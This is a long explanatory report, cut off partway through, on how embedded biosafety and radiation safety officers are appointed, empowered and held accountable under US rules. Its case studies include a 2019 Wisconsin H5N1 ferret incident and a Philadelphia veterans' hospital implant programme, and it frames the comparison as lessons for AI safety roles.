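# Biosafety officers, radiation safety officers and what they suggest for AI safety roles

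## What safety officers inside research organizations do and whom they answer to

Embedded safety officers oversee the safety of hazardous work at the organizations that employ them, under rules that come at least partly from outside those organizations. A biosafety officer inspects, advises on and investigates an institution's work with biological hazards, such as dangerous viruses. A radiation safety officer runs the radiation protection programme of a hospital, university or company licensed to use radioactive materials, and is named on the licence. US institutions that hold select agents (pathogens and toxins that US law lists as severe threats, such as the anthrax bacterium) must also designate a responsible official to ensure compliance with the rules on those agents.

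All of these people are paid by the organization they check. This is a weakness, because a manager who dislikes a finding may also set the officer's budget. But the officer is on the premises every week, knows the researchers and can hear about a faulty freezer before anyone writes it down, which an outside inspector rarely can. Companies that build AI systems employ safety staff in a comparable position, so what the older professions have learned is relevant to them.

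### One working day

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research at US universities, and its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (NIH, 2024) set out the duties of biosafety officers at the universities it funds. The guidelines cover work with engineered DNA and RNA and the organisms that carry it. The officers' duties include carrying out periodic inspections, giving researchers technical advice, planning for spills and investigating accidents.

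A biosafety officer spends the morning on an inspection. The officer checks that the safety cabinets (ventilated enclosures that draw air away from the worker's face) work, that people follow standard practices, and that the experiments on the bench match those on file with the institutional biosafety committee. This local committee, which includes members from outside the institution, reviews and approves biological research. Inspections take up a lot of the job. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* (Tran, 2025) analysed a decade of surveys of US biosafety staff, and 42% of those who answered the question about inspections in 2016 reported doing more than 100 a year.

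After lunch, a researcher who has approval to grow a modified dengue virus in cell cultures asks the biosafety officer whether she can inject it into mice under the same conditions. She probably cannot, because NIH allows laboratories to culture dengue viruses at the second of its four containment levels but recommends a higher level for injecting them into animals. The officer can explain this and help her rewrite the application, but the committee has to approve it. The officer may sit on that committee, but only as one of several members.

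When a student drops a flask and some of the culture splashes into their eye, local rules require someone to report it to the biosafety officer. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety*, for instance, requires staff to tell the officer immediately about a spill that exposes someone. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires lead researchers to report significant containment problems to the officer in writing. The officer makes sure the student sees a doctor and someone decontaminates the floor properly, and starts finding out what was in the flask.

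A reportable incident is an event that an outside rule requires an institution to disclose, usually by a deadline. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions generally have 30 days to report significant accidents, but they must immediately report a spill that causes an overt exposure in a level 2 laboratory. At levels 3 and 4, even a potential exposure requires an immediate report. Getting culture in an eye is clearly an overt exposure, so the institution must report it immediately.

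Many officers do this work alongside another job. In Tran's data, 39% of respondents in 2023 spent a quarter or less of their time on biosafety. In 2024, 18% were the only biosafety person at their institution. The surveys were voluntary and went to people with ties to a professional association or a registered committee, so they may well miss the institutions with the least biosafety staffing.

The containment levels in this story are biosafety levels, which describe the laboratory and its working practices. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and cabinets for work that might splash or spray. Level 3 adds controlled airflow, because many of the agents handled there can infect people who inhale them. Level 4 requires full-body pressure suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated unit. A separate scale, the risk group, sorts the microbes themselves, from group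 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to group 4 (serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine). The assessment starts with the risk group, but the biosafety level can end up higher or lower depending on what the researcher plans to do, as with the dengue virus and the mice. People often confuse the two scales, and one veteran complained about this in the member survey comments that ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, sent to NIH.

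### Three things that "dual accountability" can mean

Dual accountability means answering both to the employer and to an outside authority, either directly or through the institution. The route matters when the officer and the employer disagree. Suppose a student is splashed, and the officer considers it a reportable exposure but the vice-president for research does not, because the student was wearing safety glasses. How much the officer can do depends on which of three arrangements applies.

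In the weakest arrangement, which the NIH Guidelines use, the officer has no duty to report to the regulator. The officer must report significant problems, violations and accidents to the committee and the institution. The institution, its committee or the lead researcher must then report to NIH. The institution may ask the officer to write that report, but the officer's own duty is only to report internally. If the vice-president and the committee decide that nothing reportable happened, the officer has no further duty under the Guidelines. An officer who still disagrees can write to NIH, because the Guidelines let anyone, including students and neighbours, bring it a case of noncompliance. But the officer would then be using a general permission against an employer, not carrying out an assigned task.

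A stronger arrangement puts the officer's name in the licence or registration. A US hospital applying for a licence under the federal rules in eCFR's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2002) must submit the training and experience of its proposed radiation safety officer. ("Byproduct material" is the legal term for most of the radioactive material used in medicine.) The regulator therefore knows who holds the post and has had a chance to object. The check goes further for select agents, because under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* the programme must approve the responsible official after a security risk assessment by the FBI. An institution can have only one such official at a time.

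Naming a radiation safety officer on a licence does not make the officer independent. The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* reproduces guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which says the name is listed to ensure that management has found a responsible, qualified person and that this person knows about the appointment. This prevents an appointment that exists only on paper, but it does not by itself oblige the officer to tell the regulator anything, and the officer still works for the licensee. NIH also receives biosafety officers' names, on the committee roster that institutions file each year, and that roster does not make them independent either.

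The third possibility is a personal duty to inform the regulator. An officer who believes the exposure was reportable is then legally required to report it, whatever the vice-president thinks about the safety glasses, and an instruction to keep quiet is an instruction to break the rules. In an awkward meeting, the officer can say that there is no choice. The drawbacks are that the officer commits an offence by staying silent, and that researchers may become careful about what they tell a colleague who has to pass it on. NIH evidently worries that whole institutions may hold back in a similar way. Its draft replacement for the Guidelines, *Request for Comment* (2026), proposes a separate centre that would take voluntary, confidential reports of near-misses. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless the incident led to an environmental release or a laboratory-acquired infection.

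Real schemes blur these distinctions. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* described the biological safety officer that Canada was planning in 2014, whose tasks included communicating with the national public health agency "on behalf of the institution". Such an officer deals directly with the regulator but speaks for the employer. One person can also hold several posts. Tran notes that duties under the select agent rules of 2002 fell largely to existing biosafety officers, so the same employee may have approval from a federal programme for the work in one room and only an internal reporting duty for the work next door.

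The 2008 *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* describes the biosafety officer at a level 4 laboratory as an independent adviser to the head of the whole institution, while the laboratory has its own director. The officer can therefore take concerns past the person whose experiments are in question, but only as far as the head of the same organization. In its ethics statement, ABSA International expects members to provide information about risks to workers and the environment, and also to maintain confidentiality about their services. An officer whose employer wants an incident kept quiet could cite the statement to justify either disclosing it or staying silent.

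### Licences and funding conditions

Outside rules are enforced in two ways in these fields. One is licensing, which makes the work illegal without permission. A hospital may not possess or use byproduct material for medicine without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has taken over the licensing, with narrow exceptions for people who work under a licensed user's supervision. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, apart from listed exemptions. These requirements apply regardless of who funds the research.

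The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding, so violating them does not in itself make research illegal but puts the institution's funding at risk. An institution that accepts NIH support for research with engineered nucleic acids must apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects funded by a company or charity. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for that research across the institution, or require projects to get NIH approval in advance. Because these penalties can affect laboratories that did nothing wrong, every laboratory has a reason to want the others to comply. Administrators probably also have a reason to hope that a borderline event turns out not to be a violation.

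Grant conditions bind only organizations that receive funding, so NIH can encourage but not require a biotechnology firm with no NIH money to follow the Guidelines. The US government continues to use such conditions despite this limit. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* summarizes the government's 2026 policy on the riskiest life sciences research, which relies on prohibitions on federal funding. Compliance with the draft rules that NIH published in August 2026 would also remain a condition of award, as NIH (2026) confirms in its comparison of the current and proposed rules, although the draft would extend to unmodified pathogens and toxins.

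That draft would narrow the gap between the two methods by requiring NIH to approve a written assurance from the institution before any covered research could go ahead. The assurance, valid for up to four years, would set out who is responsible for compliance and how to reach the biosafety officer, if there is one. This would be much like a licence for a university that depends on NIH grants, but it would change nothing for the firm without grants.

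### Five questions for each case

An AI safety practitioner evaluates, reduces or oversees the risks of AI systems, usually inside the company building them. Some test models for dangerous abilities before release, while others work on how models behave or on policies for when to delay a release. Their position is comparable to that of biosafety and radiation safety officers because they are employees who must judge work their employer wants to continue, and people outside the organization bear part of the risk if they are wrong. The comparison does not assume that language models resemble viruses, or that every AI safety practitioner already counts as an embedded safety officer, since the rules they apply were often written by the company itself.

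Job titles are a poor guide to any of these posts. Five questions get closer to how much independence the holder has.

1. Who appoints the officer, and who can remove them? Removal deserves more attention than it usually gets. A regulator's approval at the start is worth little if a manager can dismiss the officer after the first unwelcome report. Retaliation protection, a legal bar on punishing someone for raising a safety concern or doing a safety job, belongs under this heading too.

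2. What can the officer stop? Stop authority is the recognized power to halt work judged unsafe without first getting the consent of those doing it. Plenty of officers can inspect and advise, which is useful, but a researcher in a hurry can decline advice. Even where the power exists, halting one procedure for an afternoon is a long way from keeping a facility shut.

3. Who has to hear about what, and how soon? The audience may be a committee, a regulator or the public. Under the NIH draft, institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, including reports of minor incidents that never go to NIH.

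4. What happens when management disagrees? Many rulebooks are quiet on this. One respondent to the ABSA International survey wanted the law to intervene: once an officer flags a safety gap, the institution could no longer declare itself safe, and after a major breach it would need an outside regulator's approval to restart. The comment bundled this with several other demands and drew a single "like" from fellow members, while a proposal to tie NIH awards to an institution's safety record drew nine. The association's own recommendations ask for clear authority for biosafety oversight and stop well short of an outside veto.

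5. Who judges whether the officer is competent? It could be the employer, a regulator reading a CV or a professional board that sets an exam. Biosafety staff themselves disagree about it. The respondent who wanted outside approval for restarts also wanted dedicated, credentialed officers, whereas ABSA International, which awards the credentials, urged NIH not to make them compulsory: many people cannot qualify until mid-career, and a small programme may not need someone who has.

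## US biosafety committees and officers under the NIH rules

Under the NIH Guidelines, each institution makes most of the safety decisions about its own research. This arrangement goes back to the first genetic engineering experiments. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University worked out how to insert foreign DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1974, a panel of scientists chaired by Berg warned in the journal *Science* that some of the new molecules could be hazardous, and called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. The panel feared, among other things, that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics would escape.

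A year later the National Academy of Sciences convened a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss how the work could go ahead safely. Some people wanted technicians, custodians and members of the public to attend. But according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), the participants were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and public officials, and the official summary did not contain the word "regulation". NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its funding. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill to give oversight to an independent commission instead, but major scientific organizations campaigned against it and it failed.

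Councilmember David Clem criticized this arrangement at a packed council hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, complaining that an agency with "a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" would also be enforcing the rules. Cambridge later passed its own biosafety regulations, but few other municipalities did.

### Who reviews an experiment

Each institution under the Guidelines must have a biosafety committee of at least five people who can together judge the safety of the research. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A county health official, local doctor or environmental campaigner would qualify. NIH also recommends including someone from the laboratory technical staff, a group that was not represented at Asilomar. Members may not review a project they work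 on or have a direct financial interest in.

The institution appoints all the committee members, including those from the outside community, and may set the committee's procedures. Undark found that these community members are often scientists or biosafety experts themselves.

How much review an experiment gets depends on what it involves. The Guidelines have six categories.

| Experiment | Who reviews it | When work may start |
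|---|---|---|
| Exempt work, such as using an exact copy of a DNA sequence from a single natural source | Nobody, under these rules | At once |
| Other work suited to level 1, such as engineering harmless bacteria | The committee | As soon as the researcher registers it; review follows |
| Engineering disease-causing microbes (risk groups 2 to 4) | The committee | After approval |
| Putting engineered genetic material into human research participants | The committee at the trial site, plus any other regulators | After all approvals |
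| Making genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | The committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy | After both approve |
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | The committee and the NIH director | After both approve, with at least 15 days for public comment |

NIH sets the minimum containment in advance, and the committee decides what further precautions the particular laboratory needs. With narrow exceptions, the committee needs NIH's permission to let researchers work at a lower containment level than the Guidelines specify. If the Guidelines don't cover an experiment, the committee may not approve it until NIH has decided what containment it needs.

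### What the officer can and cannot do

Every institution under the Guidelines needs a committee, but only some need a biosafety officer. An institution must appoint one if it does covered research at biosafety level 3 or 4, works with volumes above ten litres, or works with gene drives, which are genetic elements that offspring inherit more often than chance would predict and that can therefore spread through a wild population. That officer must sit on the committee.

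The Guidelines' list of the officer's duties includes advising on laboratory security but not the power to stop an experiment. The list isn't exhaustive, so an institution can give its officer that power, but it can also withdraw it. The section on the officer sets no qualifications for the role and doesn't restrict dismissal.

Under the Guidelines, the lead researcher must personally report significant accidents and violations to NIH, as well as to the officer and the committee. The officer has to report only within the institution. This is a little odd, since the officer's job is safety and the researcher's own project is the one in trouble. An officer's findings normally reach NIH only if the researcher, the committee or the institution passes them on.

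### A ferret experiment in Wisconsin

An influenza project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows how this works at level 3. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory was studying whether ferrets infected with H5N1 avian influenza would pass it to other ferrets. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020) described one of the viruses in an incident report to NIH as an engineered strain with four changes in a surface protein.

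Under the Guidelines, the lead researcher starts with a risk assessment. H5N1 viruses like these belong to risk group 3, which suggests level 3 containment, but the researcher must also consider what the engineered changes might do, how the virus spreads and the risks of working with live animals. NIH describes risk assessment in the Guidelines as "ultimately a subjective process". The researcher then signs a registration document that states where the DNA comes from, what it does, which organisms will carry it and what containment the laboratory will use.

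The committee independently assesses the containment and reviews the facilities, procedures and training of the people involved. For H5N1 strains that can spread between mammals, the Guidelines also call for monitoring workers for flu symptoms and isolating anyone with a high-risk exposure in a place chosen beforehand, rather than at home. Wisconsin's committee approved the ferret work in June 2018 at biosafety level 3 with extra precautions.

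Once work begins, the officer inspects and the committee reviews the project from time to time. After an incident in Wisconsin, the university defended itself partly by citing the kind of things an officer checks, namely the safety cabinet's current certificate and the normal reading on its pressure gauge.

On 9 December 2019, two experienced researchers were taking nasal samples from ferrets that had spent about a day in contact with infected ones. A trainee was watching, wearing a respirator with a blower that pushes filtered air through a hose into a hood. Between two rounds of sampling, the trainee noticed that the hose had come off the blower, and it was off for a few seconds.

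One of the researchers radioed the laboratory's operations manager, who called the university's responsible official because H5N1 work like this also falls under the select agent rules. The trainee went into quarantine. The official consulted doctors before ending the quarantine, and notified the Federal Select Agent Program and the university's biosafety officer.

The NIH rules required an immediate report of even a potential exposure at level 3. The responsible official and the biosafety officer decided that there hadn't been one, for six reasons:

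- The researchers had handled the animals inside a safety cabinet.
- The cabinet was working properly.
- The ferrets had been exposed too recently to be shedding virus.
- They were back in containment when the hose came off.
- The researchers had already disinfected the equipment and their protective clothing.
- The air left in the trainee's hood had passed through the filter before the hose came off.

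The programme's doctors agreed with them.

NIH's Office of Science Policy recommended a report anyway in late January, according to *Dec. 9, 2019*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's web page on the incident. The university filed it on 10 February, 63 days after the hose came off, and listed the reporter's position as Biological Safety Officer. The full committee, including its community members, had heard about the incident only five days earlier. In March, NIH wrote that the university's response appeared appropriate.

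In a *USA Today* opinion piece in April 2023, the journalist Alison Young criticized the university's handling of this incident and an earlier one. Ackerman (2023), the university's vice chancellor for research, replied the next day in *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety*, accusing Young of leaving out important facts: the university had told the select agent programme immediately, Kawaoka had told the project's funder within days, and the responsible official had told the committee's chair straight away. Young had portrayed the weeks before the report as a delay, whereas Ackerman wrote that the university had spent them in meetings with NIH.

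Ackerman is right that the university didn't hide the incident from the government, and the trainee was probably in very little danger. But university employees decided whether the NIH reporting rule applied, and they had to interpret the word "potential", which NIH's general definitions do not cover. All six of their reasons are about how unlikely an infection was. Somebody at NIH could have weighed those reasons just as well after a phone call on 9 December. The select agent programme did get such a call right away, because the responsible official considered it routine to notify the programme, while NIH received a formal report two months later.

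In the earlier incident, in December 2013, a researcher in the same laboratory accidentally pricked themselves with a needle while working with influenza virus. The university classed this as a low-risk exposure, and the researcher quarantined at home with NIH's approval. While reviewing the case, NIH noticed a discrepancy in the laboratory's quarantine plans for high-risk exposures, and the university corrected them.

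The Intercept (2022) obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents, including 18 years of incident reports that describe hundreds of accidents. In one letter, a university vice chancellor told NIH that administrators had judged home quarantine appropriate for all exotic influenza viruses. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, told The Intercept that outside health experts worried that hospital quarantine would endanger staff and tie up an isolation bed. Still, the committee is responsible for adopting emergency plans, and an outside reader apparently spotted the problem only after an accident.

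### How well the committees work

NIH counts thousands of biosafety committees, so one laboratory's accidents are a poor guide to how committees perform in general. Most of the broader evidence is about whether committees meet, keep minutes and follow procedure. Whether good committees prevent accidents is more important but harder to measure.

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes, which the Guidelines require institutions to release on request. Undark reports that many universities declined and that some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, then a hub of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

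Hammond then assessed 218 college and university committees by how they responded. According to a press article reposted in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), he concluded that they were not ready to review research that others could misuse for weapons, a job the government had in mind for them. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* reports that the Sunshine Project judged public access "adequate" at fewer than 5% of a wider group of 439 committees, which included some at companies and research institutes.

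These numbers measure willingness to answer an activist's fax, which can depend on a nervous lawyer or a helpful secretary rather than on how careful the committee is. NIH and some of the committees blamed much of the problem on universities misunderstanding broadly written guidelines. There was clearly some confusion. In the memo *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, Patterson (2004), the head of the NIH office responsible, told committees that the office had received a number of queries about how to prepare minutes and who could see them. But a committee that misread the rule on minutes may have misread others too, and confusion about minutes doesn't explain why a committee would have no record of having met.

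Two years later, the Sunshine Project (2006) announced a second survey. It gave committees about six weeks to reply and said it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any that did not.

A group of researchers also surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of those that responded were not training their members, and many were approving research through expedited reviews without the full committee, which the NIH rules forbid. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments came before the committee. The committees were reporting on themselves, and the worst ones had the least reason to reply, so actual practice was probably no better.

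More recent evidence is less complete. In late 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. Undark observed three meetings, which were livelier than the slow responses might suggest. At Columbia University, a community member with clinical research expertise asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep them from mixing. Outside members are there to raise this kind of question, though raising this one took technical knowledge.

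Staffing also seems to matter. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a study of US institutions, found that those with larger biosafety teams tended to have more effective mechanisms for reporting noncompliance. This correlation doesn't show that team size is the cause, since big research universities differ from small colleges in many other ways.

NIH sometimes steps in. Around 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, a young insect geneticist who had just joined the committee and later chaired it, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping". He had to tell senior scientists that their work wasn't good enough while he was seeking tenure, which depended on senior colleagues' approval. He thought the committee improved, and credited a dedicated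 chair and strong university support.

NIH can intervene in this way only if it learns of a problem. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of its Office of Science Policy, told Undark that NIH does not audit biosafety committees because it doesn't see auditing them as a funder's role.

### The case against local control and the case for it

Critics of self-regulation attribute these failures to the system's design. Philip Bereano criticized the committees in a 1984 article, *Institutional Biosafety Committees and the Inadequacies of Risk Regulation*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Undark that an institution has a conflict of interest when it judges the safety of a project it wants to do, and that nobody outside the institution monitors the result. He wants biosafety laws and an independent agency to enforce them.

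Ebright has also served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thinks it functions well, so his complaint is compatible with many local committees being good. But little in the system forces bad committees to improve, or even reveals which ones are bad.

Defenders of local control rely heavily on the argument that committee members know things federal officials don't. A member may know, for example, that a laboratory's ventilation is unreliable or that its most careful technician has just left. NIH admits in the Guidelines that its rules cannot anticipate every situation. Its 2026 draft would let committees add to federal requirements based on what they know about the building and the people in it.

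Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience, and that complacency makes no sense because a weak committee can get an institution into trouble in so many ways. Her argument about incentives is plausible for a university with a famous level 4 laboratory, but less convincing for one where nothing has gone wrong yet, because a weak committee saves everyone time.

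The argument from local knowledge is a good reason for local review, but it gives much weaker support for local control over what outsiders are told. Wisconsin's staff were the right people to work out what the loose hose meant, but they could have done so after telling NIH about it.

Some committees aren't very local. By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 biosafety committees between them, mostly for biotechnology firms and clinics running trials. One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, charged around $6,000 a year. Another, Advarra, had a core group of experts who sat on hundreds of committees and aimed to review proposals within six business days. David Gillum, a past president of ABSA International, doubted whether such committees truly represent an institution and its community, though he thought they met NIH's requirements. Other critics said that a company known for rejecting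 proposals might lose customers. Advarra's Daniel Eisenman replied that its pay doesn't depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation.

Boston requires anyone doing this kind of genetic research to have a biosafety committee, whether or not NIH funds them. Research at biosafety levels 3 and 4 also needs approval from an independent committee convened by the city's public health commission. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the extra review can frustrate scientists and doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. The commission's Leon Bethune disagreed, saying its laboratory inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot.

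### What the 2026 draft would change

NIH published a draft replacement for the Guidelines on 19 August 2026 and took comments, including from ABSA International, until 19 October. As of early December, it has not announced a final version, and its *Comment Form* (2026) still describes the policy as a draft. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text.

The draft would extend the rules to unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread and destroy brain tissue). It would remove genetically modified plants from the rules.

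To make room for this, NIH would let one or a few committee members approve lower-risk work on behalf of the rest. The current rules forbid this, and the 2007 and 2010 surveys counted much the same shortcut as a violation. The change is probably sensible for work with a familiar cell line, but community members would review fewer projects.

For a case like Wisconsin's, the draft's biggest change is in incident reporting. The institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of certain incidents and send a full report within 30 days. The current Guidelines already require an "immediate" report of some exposures, so the 24-hour limit partly just makes an existing duty more specific. The list of reportable incidents matters more, because at levels 3 and 4 it includes potential releases caused by equipment failure, even if the backup systems worked. Most of Wisconsin's six reasons for waiting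 amounted to saying that the other layers of protection had held, which would no longer justify a delay under the draft.

At level 2, the draft is looser in one respect. Institutions would no longer have to report every overt exposure to NIH. They would have to report one only if the person needs treatment for the specific agent, beyond first aid, or if there is a confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection. The first condition might not cover the student who got modified dengue virus in the eye, because there is no established antiviral treatment for dengue. Reporting would then depend on whether the institution considered the splash a "potential" infection, a term institutions would again have to interpret for themselves.

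The draft would let the public see much more. At present, people who want an incident report from NIH have to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the draft, incident reports that institutions post online would have to stay there for at least five years, along with any final response from NIH, although institutions could still redact some details. Institutions would also have to post committee minutes, which NIH already told them to do in its *Implementation Update* (2025) for meetings held from 1 June 2025 onwards.

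Publishing every incident could make people reluctant to report, and the confidential centre for near-misses is presumably meant to help with this. The centre would remove identifying details from reports and look for patterns across institutions, and each institution would choose how much scientific information to share. But the centre is for voluntary reports, and the mandatory list at levels 3 and 4 is so broad that many near-misses there would be made public anyway. Confidentiality may help more with everyday mistakes at level 2.

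NIH would also gain more leverage before anything goes wrong, because it could restrict or withdraw its approval of the written assurance that an institution would need for covered research. But the draft does not provide for routine NIH inspections, and its main remedy for weak committees is to give the public access to their documents.

Under the draft, the biosafety officer's position would change little. The post would remain mandatory at levels 3 and 4 and for gene drives, but no longer for large volumes alone. An institution without an officer would have to give the duties to another official, which would close a gap in the current rules. The officer would still report problems internally, and the committee would be responsible for telling NIH. Officers could contact NIH directly in one case. When a laboratory wants to work with a dangerous agent at a lower containment level than usual,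 either the committee's chair or the biosafety officer would send NIH the request.

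## The radiation safety officer in US hospitals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires US hospitals that use licensed radioactive material on patients to give their radiation safety officers enough authority to stop unsafe work (10 CFR 35.24). Biosafety officers under the NIH Guidelines, by contrast, can stop an experiment only if their institution gives them that power. Hospitals are therefore a good place to test how much stop authority achieves by itself. The test case is a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia that had such an officer and still, by the NRC's count, made reportable errors in 97 of 116 prostate cancer treatments.

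### Appointment and powers

The rule, published in full on FindLaw, requires the hospital's management to appoint the officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for implementing the radiation protection programme. Management must also put the officer's authority, duties and responsibilities in writing. NRC's *Subpart L—Records* requires the officer and management to sign these documents, and the hospital to keep them for as long as it holds the licence. These records make it hard for an officer to claim ignorance of the job later, or for a manager to deny having granted the authority.

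The hospital must then give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to do four things:

- identify radiation safety problems
- start, recommend or provide corrective actions
- stop unsafe operations
- check that people have carried out the corrective actions

The rule requires hospitals to do more than tell officers in writing that they may halt work. A hospital that lets its officer stop treatments without giving the officer time to look at them is breaking the rule. But the rule doesn't define "sufficient" or set a minimum number of hours, and it doesn't specify any situation in which the officer must stop work.

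Management approves licence applications and some changes to the radiation protection programme. It also approves the medical physicists, the nuclear pharmacists and each authorized user, meaning a doctor who may treat patients with radioactive material. The officer can halt a treatment but does not decide which doctors may give one. In a large hospital, management can appoint associate officers to help. The officer can pass tasks to them but remains responsible for the programme.

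### The committee and the officer's training

A hospital that offers at least two higher-risk kinds of treatment, such as radioactive drugs and implanted radioactive seeds, must also have a radiation safety committee. The committee oversees all uses of radioactive material under the licence. Its members must include an authorized user for each type of use, the officer, someone from the nursing service, and a manager who is neither an authorized user nor the officer.

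The hospital may add other members, but unlike a biosafety committee, the radiation committee doesn't have to include anyone from outside the institution. Because it includes a doctor for each type of treatment, the people whose work is under review can easily outnumber the officer.

The rules are stricter about the officer's competence. Biosafety credentials are voluntary, whereas a hospital's radiation safety officer has to qualify by one of the routes in 10 CFR 35.50, which FindLaw also reproduces:

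- Certification by a specialty board that the NRC or a state recognizes. One version requires a science or engineering degree, five years of professional experience in radiation protection (graduate study can replace up to two) and an exam. Another requires a higher degree in physics or a similar subject, two years of supervised work in medical physics and an exam.
- Two hundred hours of classroom and laboratory training, plus a year of full-time work under the officer named on another licence. An experienced officer must then attest in writing that the candidate can do the job independently.
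- Existing standing as a certified medical physicist, or as a doctor, physicist or pharmacist already authorized on a licence, together with experience in the radiation safety side of similar work.

Everyone also needs training in the particular uses that the hospital is licensed for.

The last of these routes allows a doctor who treats patients with radioactive material to serve as the safety officer too. On a new licence, the regulator can approve one person for both posts at the same time. This is convenient for a small clinic, where the doctor may be the only person who understands the equipment. But the doctor would then be responsible for stopping their own unsafe treatments, and it is hard to see who else would notice if they didn't.

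### Replacing an officer, and the role of the states

A hospital must get its licence amended before it changes its radiation safety officer, according to NRC training slides on the medical rules, so that the regulator sees the successor's qualifications first. It can use a temporary officer without an amendment for up to 60 days a year, but it must notify the regulator. Temporary officers need the same qualifications as permanent ones, sign the same agreement and get the same powers.

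These requirements regulate the appointment of an officer much more closely than the removal of one. Section 35.24 does not limit management's reasons for removing an officer. A hospital with a qualified substitute could dismiss an officer after an unwelcome audit and keep treating patients while it applied for the amendment. Any protection for the dismissed officer would come from separate rules on retaliation.

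In much of the country, a state agency regulates the medical use of radioactive material. When the NRC published its new medical rules in 2002, it regulated this use in 18 states, with about 1,700 licensees. The other 32 states had agreements to regulate it themselves. Having a state regulator makes less difference to officers than it might. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32*, for example, repeats the federal wording on officers almost exactly. States with agreements must keep their programmes compatible with the federal one, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that this obliges them to adopt certain NRC changes.

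The federal wording may change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed what it called the most significant update to its medical rules in years. According to the NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, the proposal responds to an executive order that told the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and it would cut requirements the agency considers overly prescriptive.

### Who gets the blame

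When a hospital breaks the rules, the NRC normally takes action against the licensee, which is the hospital or its parent organization. The officer's signed agreement does not transfer that liability to the officer.

Under 10 CFR 30.10, the NRC can take enforcement action against individuals, including contractors and consultants, whose deliberate misconduct causes a licensee to break a rule, or would have done so if nobody had caught it. The same applies to anyone who knowingly gives the NRC or the licensee information that is incomplete or inaccurate in some important respect.

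An officer who knows that the hospital must report an error and helps to hide it has probably committed deliberate misconduct, while one who misses a problem or falls behind on audits has not. The hospital has the duty to report, but this rule gives the officer a personal reason to make sure that it does, and makes it risky for the officer to obey an instruction to keep quiet.

Officers who speak up have some protection. The main rule for radioactive materials licences is 10 CFR 30.7, and the NRC has near-identical rules for other kinds of licence. One of these, eCFR's *Employee protection*, bars licensees and their contractors from discriminating against employees for certain protected activities. Discrimination includes dismissal and changes to pay or conditions. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984), protected activities in the reactor industry include telling the NRC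 about possible violations. Another rule, NRC's *Employee protection*, prohibits the same discrimination for activities protected under the materials rules.

These rules protect anyone who raises a concern, from the safety officer to a contract physicist. A hospital can still dismiss an officer for poor work, so a dispute is likely to depend on the real reason for the dismissal.

### 116 implants in Philadelphia

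The Philadelphia hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which since March 2003 has held a single NRC master licence for all its hospitals, an unusual arrangement. According to an NRC fact sheet, the VA's own National Health Physics Program issues permits to the hospitals, inspects them and investigates incidents, while the NRC oversees the VA. So the inspectors who most often visited the Philadelphia hospital worked for the same department as its staff.

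In February 2002 the hospital began offering brachytherapy, in which a doctor treats prostate cancer by implanting dozens of tiny radioactive seeds in the gland. Contract doctors and physicists provided the service. The inspection report by the NRC (2009) describes the intended procedure. The doctor prescribes the dose in a document called a written directive, and a physicist plans where the seeds should go. The doctor implants them, and the patient has a CT scan, typically the next day. A physicist loads the scan into planning software, calculates the dose the prostate is actually receiving, and compares it with the prescription.

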